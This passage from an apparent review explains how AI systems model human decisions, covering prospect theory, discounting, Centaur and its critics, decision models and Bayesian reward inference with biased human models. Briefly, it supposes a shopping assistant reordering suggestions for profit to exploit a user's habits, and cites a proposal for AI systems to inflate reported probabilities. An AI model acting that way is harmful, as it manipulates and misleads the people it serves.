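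Suppose the household robot has brought her coffee once a day for ten days. Nine trips went well, worth 10 each, and one ended in a spill, worth −20, so the average is 7. Fetching the coffee herself is worth 8. With the usual settings of d = 0.25 and τ = 0.71, and no noise, a spill that happened yesterday has a retrieval probability of 7%. The robot's blended value is then 7.8, so she fetches the coffee herself. If the spill happened on the first day, the probability is 3% and the blended value is 9.1, so she sends the robot. Boltzmann rationality takes the robot's value as given, so it does not itself model any effect of the order of events.

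In both cases the spill gets less weight than its true frequency of 10%. Prospect theory, with the settings used earlier, instead gives a stated 10% risk a weight of 19%. An agent that predicts her reaction to a rare accident therefore needs to account for whether somebody told her the risk or she learned it from experience.

Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024), in *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, tested the model on 400 people who spent 40 rounds looking for the most valuable of four targets in a maze. They loaded each person's earlier moves into the model's memory and had it predict that person's next target. When people could see the whole maze and the best target was not much further away than a poorer one, the model was right 69% of the time, compared with 66% and 65% for two language models that are now old. When people saw one square at a time and the best target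 was much further away, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 60% and 54%. Its advantage came in the first ten rounds, when there was little data to learn from. The researchers used the model's default settings throughout, so fitting them to people might have narrowed the gap where it did worse.

Gonzalez's institute now hopes to use such models in public health. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues describe simulating how people's memories fade and attention shifts to predict who will stay engaged with a health programme, so that limited help goes to those most likely to benefit.

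### Mistakes, sensible economies and preferences

Much of the research that followed Kahneman and Tversky treats departures from the textbook model of choice as errors, or biases. Supporters of resource rationality reply that the textbook model leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes, and that many apparent errors are sensible ways to save effort. Both accounts imply that the person has misjudged an option, but they differ on whether she should have thought harder. A third possibility is that she may simply hate losing money, in which case λ describes her taste rather than an error.

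In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate tastes from misjudgements by removing the risk. Participants put a price on sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In one version they would receive the contents of a box opened at random. In the other they would receive the average of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk cannot affect the value of a certain $22.50, yet the fourfold pattern and apparent loss aversion both appeared in the riskless version at about the same strength. People who showed these patterns strongly in one version also tended to do so in the other. Oprea concludes that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects the difficulty of the calculation.

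Critics think the participants were confused. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made mistakes on comprehension questions about the instructions. The other 25% mostly priced the riskless boxes correctly and the risky ones as prospect theory predicts, which suggests that their attitudes to risk were real. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada*, answers that the critics focus too narrowly on the median participant. He reports that even among people who passed the checks, errors on riskless boxes leaned strongly in the direction prospect theory would predict. The dispute is unresolved, but the critics' result makes it risky to assume that all loss aversion comes from errors in arithmetic.

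The evidence about time is stronger. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked people to value immediate payments such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%, which is worth $30.64. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, just as hyperbolic discounters do with delays. The pattern was 86% as strong as in choices about real delays. With real delays, the pattern almost vanished when people were sure of their answers and gave the same answer twice. From this, the researchers estimate that misjudgement causes at least 90% of the decline in impatience as delays lengthen.

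This does not explain the reversal between 10 today and 15 tomorrow. Enke and colleagues found that difficulty distorts estimates based on the shape of the discounting curve, but not estimates from experiments that delay both payments by the same amount, as the worked example does. Some people may really prefer having things now. The experiments also do not show whether the misjudgements are sensible. Oprea allows that they may be the best people can do given the effort of thinking, and checking this would require measuring that effort.

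### When an agent should correct a choice

Suppose an assistant manages the woman's savings, and she tells it to take 10 now instead of 15 later. If she made an error, the assistant would help her by pointing it out. If she took a sensible shortcut, asking her to reconsider every small choice would take more of her attention than it saved. The assistant should still do the full calculation itself, using her values, rather than copy her shortcut, because the calculation takes it almost no effort. If she really does want the money now, correcting her means overriding her. But a month ago she wanted to wait, and hyperbolic discounting gives no reason to favor either preference.

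A person's circumstances can make an impatient choice correct. If prices rise 20% a year, $550 in a year buys what $458 buys today, so taking $500 now is the better deal. Ruggeri and colleagues found the strongest preference for immediate gains in countries with very high inflation, and they consider it rational there. An assistant that ignored inflation would mistake this preference for a bias.

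Some designs assume an answer to the dispute. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) simulates a machine that discounts the future at a fixed rate and works with a human partner who discounts it hyperbolically and whose impatience the machine has to learn. The machine therefore follows the plan that is consistent over time, whatever its partner wants at the moment. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) proposes altering the probabilities an AI system reports to offset how people distort them. With γ at 0.61, the system would have to report an 80% chance as about 95%, which would mislead someone who weighs probabilities accurately.

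Fitting a discount rate to her behaviour doesn't establish what she values either. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that the result may be an artefact of the method. Asking how sure she is may help. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. An assistant could offer its calculation when she is unsure and otherwise do as she asks, although a confident person can still be wrong.

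## Models trained on human behaviour and how well they generalise

Hyperbolic discounting has one adjustable number and prospect theory has three. Researchers can easily interpret theories this small and fit them to a few dozen choices, but the theories miss any regularity their inventors left out. A neural network trained on records of human choices can instead learn regularities from the data. Such networks now predict choices in many experiments better than hand-written theories do, but researchers can't read a theory directly from them.

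Suppose a company trains a network on recordings from a thousand homes and installs it in the household robot. The robot has to predict the behaviour of a woman who does not appear in the recordings. Eventually it also has to predict what she will do in a situation the recordings don't cover, such as the week she moves house. Once the robot acts on its predictions, she will respond to it, so she may stop behaving as people did before they had robots. A network can generalise well to new people but badly to new tasks, or well to both and still fail when people react to the robot.

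### Networks that begin with a theory

Human choices are noisy, so a network that starts with no assumptions needs a great many of them to learn from. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and colleagues reduced this need by first training a network on artificial choices between gambles, generated by an existing psychological theory, and then on a much smaller set of choices by real people. The network thus began with the theory's predictions and adjusted them where people chose differently. It predicted human choices better than previous models on two standard collections of gambles. The researchers also released a far larger collection, with more than 240,000 human judgements on more than 13,000 problems.

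Two years later, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used this kind of data to test theories. They started with a classic theory and replaced its hand-written parts, step by step, with networks that could learn a curve of any shape. If a network made the theory much better at predicting people's choices, the part it replaced was wrong. This produced a more accurate model of risky choice that researchers could still understand.

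Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, extended the method from gambles to learning. They had 862 people play a game with four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over 150 rounds. The standard account of such learning comes from reinforcement learning itself. The person keeps a running estimate Q of what each option is worth, and after each reward r she updates it:

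Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far her estimate moves towards the latest result. If she expected 50 points and got 80, an α of 0.3 raises her estimate to 59. This estimate is all she remembers about the option's rewards, so a steady run of middling rewards can leave her with the same number as a mixture of very high and very low ones.

Eckstein and colleagues compared the best hand-written model of this type with an unrestricted network, then built three hybrids of the two. They trained each model on data from 690 people and tested it on data from 86 others. Guessing would correctly predict 25% of choices.

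| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | One running estimate per option, updated by formula | 60.6% |
| Learned update rule | The same estimates, updated by a network | 60.8% |
| With context | Also the estimates for the other options | 65.4% |
| With memory | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything in the past | 68.3% |

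Replacing the formula with a network made no significant difference, and the rule the network learned was nearly the same as the formula. So the formula was about right for the information it had, but the model had too little memory. The hybrid with memory predicted as well as the unrestricted network and was still simple enough to analyse. Some of its memory variables tracked only the last few rewards, while others tracked how high rewards had been overall. When the most important variable was high, a small difference in points changed an option's value a great deal. This variable also predicted how quickly people responded, although the researchers had not trained the model on response times.

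When the models played the game by themselves, those without memory behaved less like people. People were more likely to stay with an option when its reward had just risen than when it had just fallen, while the hand-written model was more likely to stay after a fall. People made the same choice for an average of 6.9 rounds in a row. The hybrid with memory averaged 7.5 rounds, which was not significantly different, but the hybrid with only a learned rule averaged 4.5.

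A robot that assumed the simple model would misinterpret this person's choices. If she stays with an option after it gives her 60 points, but later leaves it after the same reward, the robot has to conclude that her taste changed or that she made a mistake. In the better model, the same reward is worth more or less to her depending on what came before. The study tested new people with new sequences of rewards, but always in the same game.

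### Centaur

Centaur covers many kinds of experiment at once and contains no hand-written psychological theory. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) first described it in a preprint, *Centaur*, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter language model, and rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each text records one person's choices and their results over a whole session. In one passage, lottery N offers 4 points with a probability of 80%, lottery U offers 3 points for certain, and the participant presses U.

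Llama's own parameters stayed fixed during the extra training, or fine-tuning. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input X by large matrices, and the researchers added a small correction to each such matrix W, so that the output became

XW + αXL₁L₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices that the training adjusts, and α (unrelated to the learning rate) sets the strength of the correction. The matrices add only 0.15% to the number of parameters. The training counted only errors in predicting what the person did, so Centaur did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single chip. More passes led to overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

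To measure accuracy, Binz and colleagues averaged −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and a score of 0.69 to a coin toss.

Their first test used the 10% of participants in each experiment whom they had left out of the training data. The other tests used experiments missing from Psych-101. One changed the cover story of the "two-step task", in which people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. Psychologists use this task to distinguish people who plan ahead from those who repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur had trained on the spaceship version and was tested on one with magic carpets. Another test changed the structure of a game by adding a third slot machine to the two that Centaur had trained on. The last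 used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, and the researchers had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. The table gives each score with the typical probability it corresponds to.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
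| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| New domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models in every experiment but one. This is strong evidence, although the comparison slightly favoured Centaur. Centaur is given each person's session up to the choice it is predicting, so it can adjust to that person's habits. The specialised models used one set of parameter values for everybody, whereas psychologists often fit such models to each person separately.

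The tests on new tasks need more careful interpretation. When the game gained a third option, the specialised model did little better than guessing, because Binz and colleagues took its settings from the two-option game. A psychologist would normally refit the model first. A robot in an unfamiliar situation can't do that, so the comparison is relevant to robots even if it isn't a fair test of the theory. The three-option game was also not as new as it sounds, since Psych-101 includes similar games with more than three options. The logic test had no specialised model for comparison, so Centaur only had to improve on Llama.

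Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six more experiments from outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. Centaur predicted people well in all six, while smaller models and models without fine-tuning did so less consistently. Minitaur, a version built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did well on tasks close to its training data but less well on tasks further from it. Much of Centaur's ability to handle new tasks therefore seems to come from what the large language model had already learned from text.

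Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating their behaviour from start to finish, because the model is given the person's real earlier choices before each prediction. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own earlier choices. In the slot machine game it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the two-step task its simulated players included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, much as a human group does. These results are encouraging but come from few tasks, and Musslick (2025) considered Centaur's ability to generate behaviour "largely untested".

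### Ignored instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions change when the instructions do, as people's behaviour does. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best, including one in which participants press I or J to decide whether to plant trees in a garden. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always output J, and in a third they deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

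Centaur fitted the human choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks, even when it was ordered to output J. A model that obeyed that order would have fitted the choices very poorly. Centaur also beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions, and on two of the four when it was given only the sequence of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and does not understand the tasks. However, it predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

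The order to output J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text still contained a long record of somebody pressing both keys, and a sensible forecaster would conclude that this participant was ignoring the order. The bare sequences of keys are harder to explain away. But people do produce runs and cycles, as the reward game showed, so a model that captures them has learned something true about people. The worry is that it will keep predicting old habits after they stop applying. If the woman has just replaced her pale rug with a washable one and said that everybody can walk on it, a robot that forecasts from her past routes will keep expecting detours.

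In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that nothing in Centaur imposes even the most basic limits of human thought, so absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. O'Grady (2025) reported examples for *Science*, including recalling far too many digits and responding at superhuman speed. A hand-written model of memory would not recall too many digits, because its equations include forgetting. Centaur has learned how much people forget only in the situations its data cover.

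### Prediction and the mechanism behind it

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. They point out that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, whereas fine-tuning could teach a language model that pattern as readily as the true one. In their view, a theory that can fit any pattern does not explain the patterns it fits.

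Binz and colleagues had used Centaur to predict the responses of players in economic games, some human and others artificial agents with matching statistics. It correctly predicted about 64% of the human responses and 35% of the artificial ones, and people perform similarly. So the finished model's predictions do fit human behaviour in particular. Orr and colleagues' point still holds, because it concerns the training method, which would have produced a model of something else if given other data. They also count 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, but that figure includes all of Llama, and fine-tuning adjusted only about ten parameters per choice.

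Translating the experiments into text creates a separate difficulty. Many of the originals used pictures or strict time limits, and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the text versions. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) describes Centaur as reading a story about somebody in an experiment and predicting how it continues. On this account, Centaur performs one task rather than 160 and can learn only patterns that are preserved in the text. A household robot sees movement, hesitation and glances, most of which would have to be described in words before a model like Centaur could use them.

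Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output. To show that Centaur's fit is weak evidence of such a mechanism, they gave other language models a description of the two-step task without fine-tuning them on it. These models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

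*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model without Centaur's training can match people's results using different methods. People and models pressed buttons and watched the colours that appeared, to find the one button in four that usually showed red. People found it in about 61% of games, and so did the best language model. But the models chose less informative buttons than people did, and those that reasoned at length made up for this by drawing better conclusions from what they saw. An agent that used such a model would do well at predicting the final answer but would often be wrong about which button a person would press next.

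Centaur's creators do not appear to have answered these criticisms directly. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but had received no response when it published. The article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who had no part in either study. He thinks the results do not refute the wider programme, since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but that they do shift the burden of proof. When the *Nature* paper came out, Binz himself said that other researchers needed to validate the model, as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*. The *Nature* paper also puts less emphasis on a unified model of the mind than the preprint did, and leaves a unified theory to future work.

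The paper already contains a partial reply, because it uses Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. A rule that blended the two considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and can be written on one line. The blended rule is therefore more useful than Centaur for an agent that has to explain its decisions. Other researchers train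 language models to put such explanations into words.

### Differences between people and cultures

Testing a model on new participants shows only that it works for more people like those in its training data. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is heavily skewed towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. The dataset also contains little information about individuals, such as age, personality or income, so Centaur can learn how someone differs from the average only from their choices. The team has started a successor, Psych-201, and plans to quadruple the data and include a broader range of people.

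An average can also hide disagreement between people. Language models often hide it too, because they tend to repeat the most common human answer when asked a question many times. Decision models, a new class of AI system, may capture this disagreement better. They read a description of a situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, November 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models as stand-ins for people in economic research.

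The first comparison used a survey that asked American households how they would adjust their spending if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. The researchers gave the models the age, education, income and other details of 1,000 respondents. Most of the language models matched the spread of human answers less well than a model that treated the survey's seven possible answers as equally likely. The four leading decision models matched this spread better than every language model, and were about as good at giving typical answers.

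In five economic games, which test traits such as generosity and appetite for risk, the leading decision models again came closer than the language models to the spread of human answers in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models were better at giving typical answers. Several scored as more typical than people do, because always giving the most common answer earns a high score on this measure.

The last comparison used a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with different hours or the option of working from home, at varying wages. As the wage gap widened, the share of applicants choosing the better-paid job rose gradually. The decision models reproduced this curve, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. Saxena and colleagues removed random choices before comparing the curves. An estimated 25% to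 30% of applicants had chosen at random through inattention, while the rate of random choices was less than 10% for all but one of the models.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. The spending and job data are American, and Saxena and colleagues cite a test in which Jev, one of the most popular decision models, defaulted to American values. All the human data were public before the models were trained, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

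A model that accurately describes a population may still fail to predict what one person wants. If 60% of people would take the job at home, a decision model that returns 60% is perfectly calibrated, but that figure doesn't reveal a particular applicant's preference. An economist simulating a city needs only the 60%, and decision models can run such simulations in roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the time a language model takes. The same speed could help developers who train assistants on simulated users. But the robot serves one woman, and a model that matches the population well gives it only a starting guess about her. Better general models may not help either. Saxena and colleagues warn that the most capable ones often become too rational to resemble people.

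### People who react to the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that rules fitted to past behaviour can fail once a government uses them to set policy, because people adapt to the policy. Any system that acts on predictions of people's behaviour faces the same problem. Suppose a shopping assistant suggests the best item first and learns that its user nearly always accepts the first suggestion. If it then starts to put more profitable items first, the user will notice after a few bad purchases and begin to skip them, so the data that justified the change will no longer describe her behaviour.

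Economists responded to Lucas by modelling people as perfect optimisers, who work out the best reply to any policy. A cognitive model of learning is meant to be more realistic. It describes how a person updates her expectations, so a designer can use it to simulate how her habits would change in a world that includes the AI system. The forecast depends on how accurately the model describes learning, so the missing memory variables in the reward game matter outside psychology too.

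Saxena and colleagues hope that AI stand-ins will adapt to new policies as people do, but their tests could not show this because each involved a single decision in a situation fixed beforehand. Eckstein and colleagues also set the rewards in their game in advance, so participants had no reason to outguess a model of their behaviour. Centaur's parameters are also fixed after training, so it can track how a person adapts only through the history in its input.

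People respond to being watched by a learner. Participants changed their routes across the coloured tiles for an observer's benefit. To find out how much this reduces a trained model's accuracy, researchers could fit a model to behaviour recorded before an assistant arrives, let the assistant act on the model's predictions, and measure their accuracy each week. Retraining on the newer behaviour might restore accuracy for a while, but the assistant would then act differently, and its users could adapt again.

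## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

A shopping assistant could predict every doughnut its user buys and still be unable to determine whether to offer her more. It should help her avoid the temptation if she is trying to eat healthily and keeps giving in, but not interfere if she just likes doughnuts. To distinguish these cases, the assistant needs reward inference, which means working out what she wants from what she chooses, and the result depends on its model of how she makes decisions.

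### How the human model changes the conclusion

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the search for one best reward function with a probability for each candidate. The designer first lists the goals a person might have and gives each a starting probability, called a prior. The human model then supplies the probability of the observed behaviour under each goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

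P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(behaviour | g) × P(g)

The sum runs over all the candidate goals *g*, so that the updated probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant considers two goals, "health" and "doughnuts", and starts with 50% for each. The woman buys a doughnut. Under a near-rational human model, someone who wants health would do this with probability 0.1 and someone who wants doughnuts with probability 0.9. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.05 and 0.45, so the probability of health falls to 10%. A second model allows for temptation and raises the probability that someone who wants health buys a doughnut once she is near the counter to 0.6. For the same purchase and priors, the products are 0.30 and 0.45, so the probability of health falls only to 40%.

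The next day she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The temptation model can explain this, because someone who wants health and knows her weakness has a reason to stay away. If the detour has a probability of 0.6 under health and 0.05 under doughnuts in this model, multiplying by the current probability of each goal gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the probability that she wants health rises from 40% to 89%. In the near-rational model, a person who can walk past the counter gains nothing by avoiding it. If the detour has a probability of 0.05 under either goal in that model, the probability that she wants health stays at 10%.

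The assistant can treat the model as one more unknown instead of picking one in advance, starting with 50% confidence in each. After both days, it should be 89% confident that the temptation model is right and 80% confident, across both models, that she wants health.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this joint inference to simulated people looking for lunch in a small town. The town has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The program has to infer how much a person values each place, which places she believes are open, how steeply she discounts the future and how noisy her choices are. It also has to infer whether she discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether she is naive, like the gym members who didn't foresee their change of heart, or sophisticated,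 like those who did. The program works through a grid of combinations, calculates the probability of her walk under each one and applies Bayes' rule.

The program models a naive person as predicting her choice at the doughnut shop using the delay she faces now, and a sophisticated person as setting the delay to zero. It also gives each meal one value on arrival and another a step later, so it can represent food that is tempting at the door and less rewarding afterwards.

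Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch is closer to her starting point, so this is an inefficient way to get a doughnut. The program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she passed them. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and reaches the cafe. She may be sophisticated, but if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The program keeps both explanations because one walk isn't enough to tell which is right.

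Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once took Beth's route to the cafe. The program assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and can explain the detour only as noise.

To check whether these conclusions were sensible, the researchers asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants were told that the walker had gone to the cafe twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without any background information. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for the participants and the program, and in both cases false beliefs and plain preferences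 ranked above temptation. In the third, 50 participants saw the set of three walks, and 54% said that the person preferred the cafe.

That last result is less impressive than the closeness of 54% and 59% suggests. The 54% is the share of people who chose the cafe over the doughnuts (27 of 50), which is a different quantity from the program's 59% confidence. The result does show that many people don't simply count choices, since counting would have favoured the doughnuts. A larger problem is that people can misread strangers, so a program that agrees with them may share their mistakes. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.

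There may also be no correct answer to check an inference against. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) reports an example that Evans gave in an interview, of someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Her choice could reflect a bias, or she could value living for the moment, and Evans thinks that telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general. The doughnut calculation avoids this problem only because it considers so few goals. It leaves out the possibility that the woman wants both health and the occasional doughnut, and regrets neither.

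### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a correct model of a person's bias helps a robot, and how much an incorrect one hurts. They used simulated people because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person or observe her true reward function.

Their rational person plans with the Bellman update, a standard calculation in reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each state from the states that can follow it:

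V(s) ← max over *a* of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

For each action *a*, a planner adds the reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′ and averages this sum over the possible next states. The planner keeps the average for the best action and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues produced eight biases by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

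| Part of the update | Bias that results from changing it |
|---|---|
| The choice of the best action | Boltzmann rationality |
| The probabilities of the next states | Optimism or pessimism; an illusion of control, in which likely outcomes seem nearly certain |
| The reward | A version of prospect theory |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring about the most intense moment instead of the total |
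| The discounting | A lower discount factor; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

They tested these people in three domains. The first consisted of 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The second was a grid with holes to avoid, and the third was a driving simulator in which a car merges into a lane between two others. They scored the robot by the probability it gave to the true reward function after watching the people act.

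When the robot knew a person's bias exactly, it often learned more about what she wanted than it learned about a rational person, contrary to what Chan and colleagues expected. In the random worlds, every bias except the prospect theory one had at least one strength at which the robot learned more from 30 observed steps than from 30 steps by the rational person. It often learned less from extreme versions of a bias.

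The driving task shows how this can happen. The simulated driver had one of four reward functions. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the other cars under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing about which one she had. The typical probability it assigned to the true one stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. If she planned only three steps ahead, she still merged under some reward functions, but left the road to overtake the car in front when she cared enough about speed, so the typical probability rose to 50%.

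Random errors can also show how much a person cares about something. A perfectly rational person always walks around the pale rug, whether she cares about it slightly or a great deal, but a Boltzmann-rational person does so more often the more she cares. A robot that watches her for long enough can therefore infer how much she cares. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely.

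All of this assumes that the robot has the right model. When the robot assumed Boltzmann rationality with a β of 10 but the person had some other bias, it could end up with worse beliefs than it started with. In one version of the grid, a large reward is far away and a small one is nearby. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the large reward and walks to the small one. The robot assumes that she considered both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. The high β causes part of this error, since a robot that assumed a β of 0 would have kept its starting beliefs.

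Designers will rarely know how strong a person's bias is, so the most useful result may be that the robot often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better when it confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon. Chan and colleagues say that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model. Each of their simulated people had a single bias, while real people have a mixture.

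### People who stop planning early

Chan and colleagues model a person with a short horizon as giving no weight to anything beyond it. People more often plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces a human model that does this. One of its test tasks is a maze with three coloured gems and several locked doors, where each key can be used only once.

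Whenever the simulated person reaches the end of her plan, or something unexpected happens, she draws a random budget for how many positions to consider. She searches within that budget, favouring moves that seem to bring her closer to her gem, and then heads for a promising position she found. Her mistakes therefore come from her planning, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person knows the value of every action and sometimes picks a poor one anyway.

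The observing program starts with a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives less weight to the hypotheses that predicted a different move, and it extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it. Standard Bayesian methods have to solve the whole maze for every possible goal beforehand. The observing program took less than a second per step on average, compared with about two and a half minutes for a standard method that still failed to find a solution.

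The program can also infer a person's goal when she will never reach it. In one example, she uses her key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, when she should first have collected two other keys. This leaves her stuck, but the program still correctly infers that she wanted the blue gem. In another, she picks up one key and then turns back for a second. The Boltzmann method keeps favouring the wrong gem after she turns back, because it treats backtracking as a fairly common random error.

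Eight people guessed the goals behind ten such walks. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new program's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method's. This small pilot study measured agreement with observers, as the lunch experiments did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people do the tasks themselves. After three quarters of the moves, the program identified the right gem out of three 79% of the time, and in a game of spelling words with blocks it identified the right word out of five 73% of the time. These results are better evidence than the correlation because the researchers could check the answers.

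Later work extends the approach to physical tasks. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on how people infer what somebody is building out of blocks. Its planning model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.88. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to give their program a finite list of goals, but the robot system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) writes a short computer program for each goal it considers, which can specify details such as the order of the steps. Such a system could in principle consider goals that no designer thought to list, such as wanting a doughnut only on Fridays.

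### What a person fails to notice

People also plan badly because they overlook things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who keeps only some objects in mind and then plans perfectly for that simplified road. Her choice of objects depends on how much each one improves her plan, a penalty for each object she thinks about, and habit. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

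The researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver who tends to ignore ice, and tried to explain them with standard reward inference. They gave the method her true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving over ice, random errors and a different discount factor. The method had to attribute to her a liking for ice, and the best-fitting model still drove erratically and sometimes missed the destination. It also crossed mainly the first of two icy patches, while the original driver crossed both about equally often.

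Banerjee and colleagues' method could estimate simulated drivers' habits from about 12 minutes of driving per driver, in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. In a simpler test, it estimated a tendency to ignore parked cars less accurately than a tendency to ignore traffic cones. Hitting a parked car is so bad that a driver watches for parked cars whatever her habits, so her driving reveals little about them. The habits with the worst consequences may therefore be the hardest to detect. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried the method on human drivers, and they assume that the driver's goals are already known.

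Other papers model different limits on human decision making. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with imperfect memories. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users of a recommendation service who decide deliberately whether to start watching but impulsively how long to continue. Under that model, an hour of viewing is weak evidence that a user wanted to watch for that long.

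### Gains on human data

Richer human models improve results much more in simulations than on records of real behaviour. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a model that infers both a person's goals and how much thinking she does. In simulated mazes, it predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, but the simulated walkers planned exactly as it assumes.

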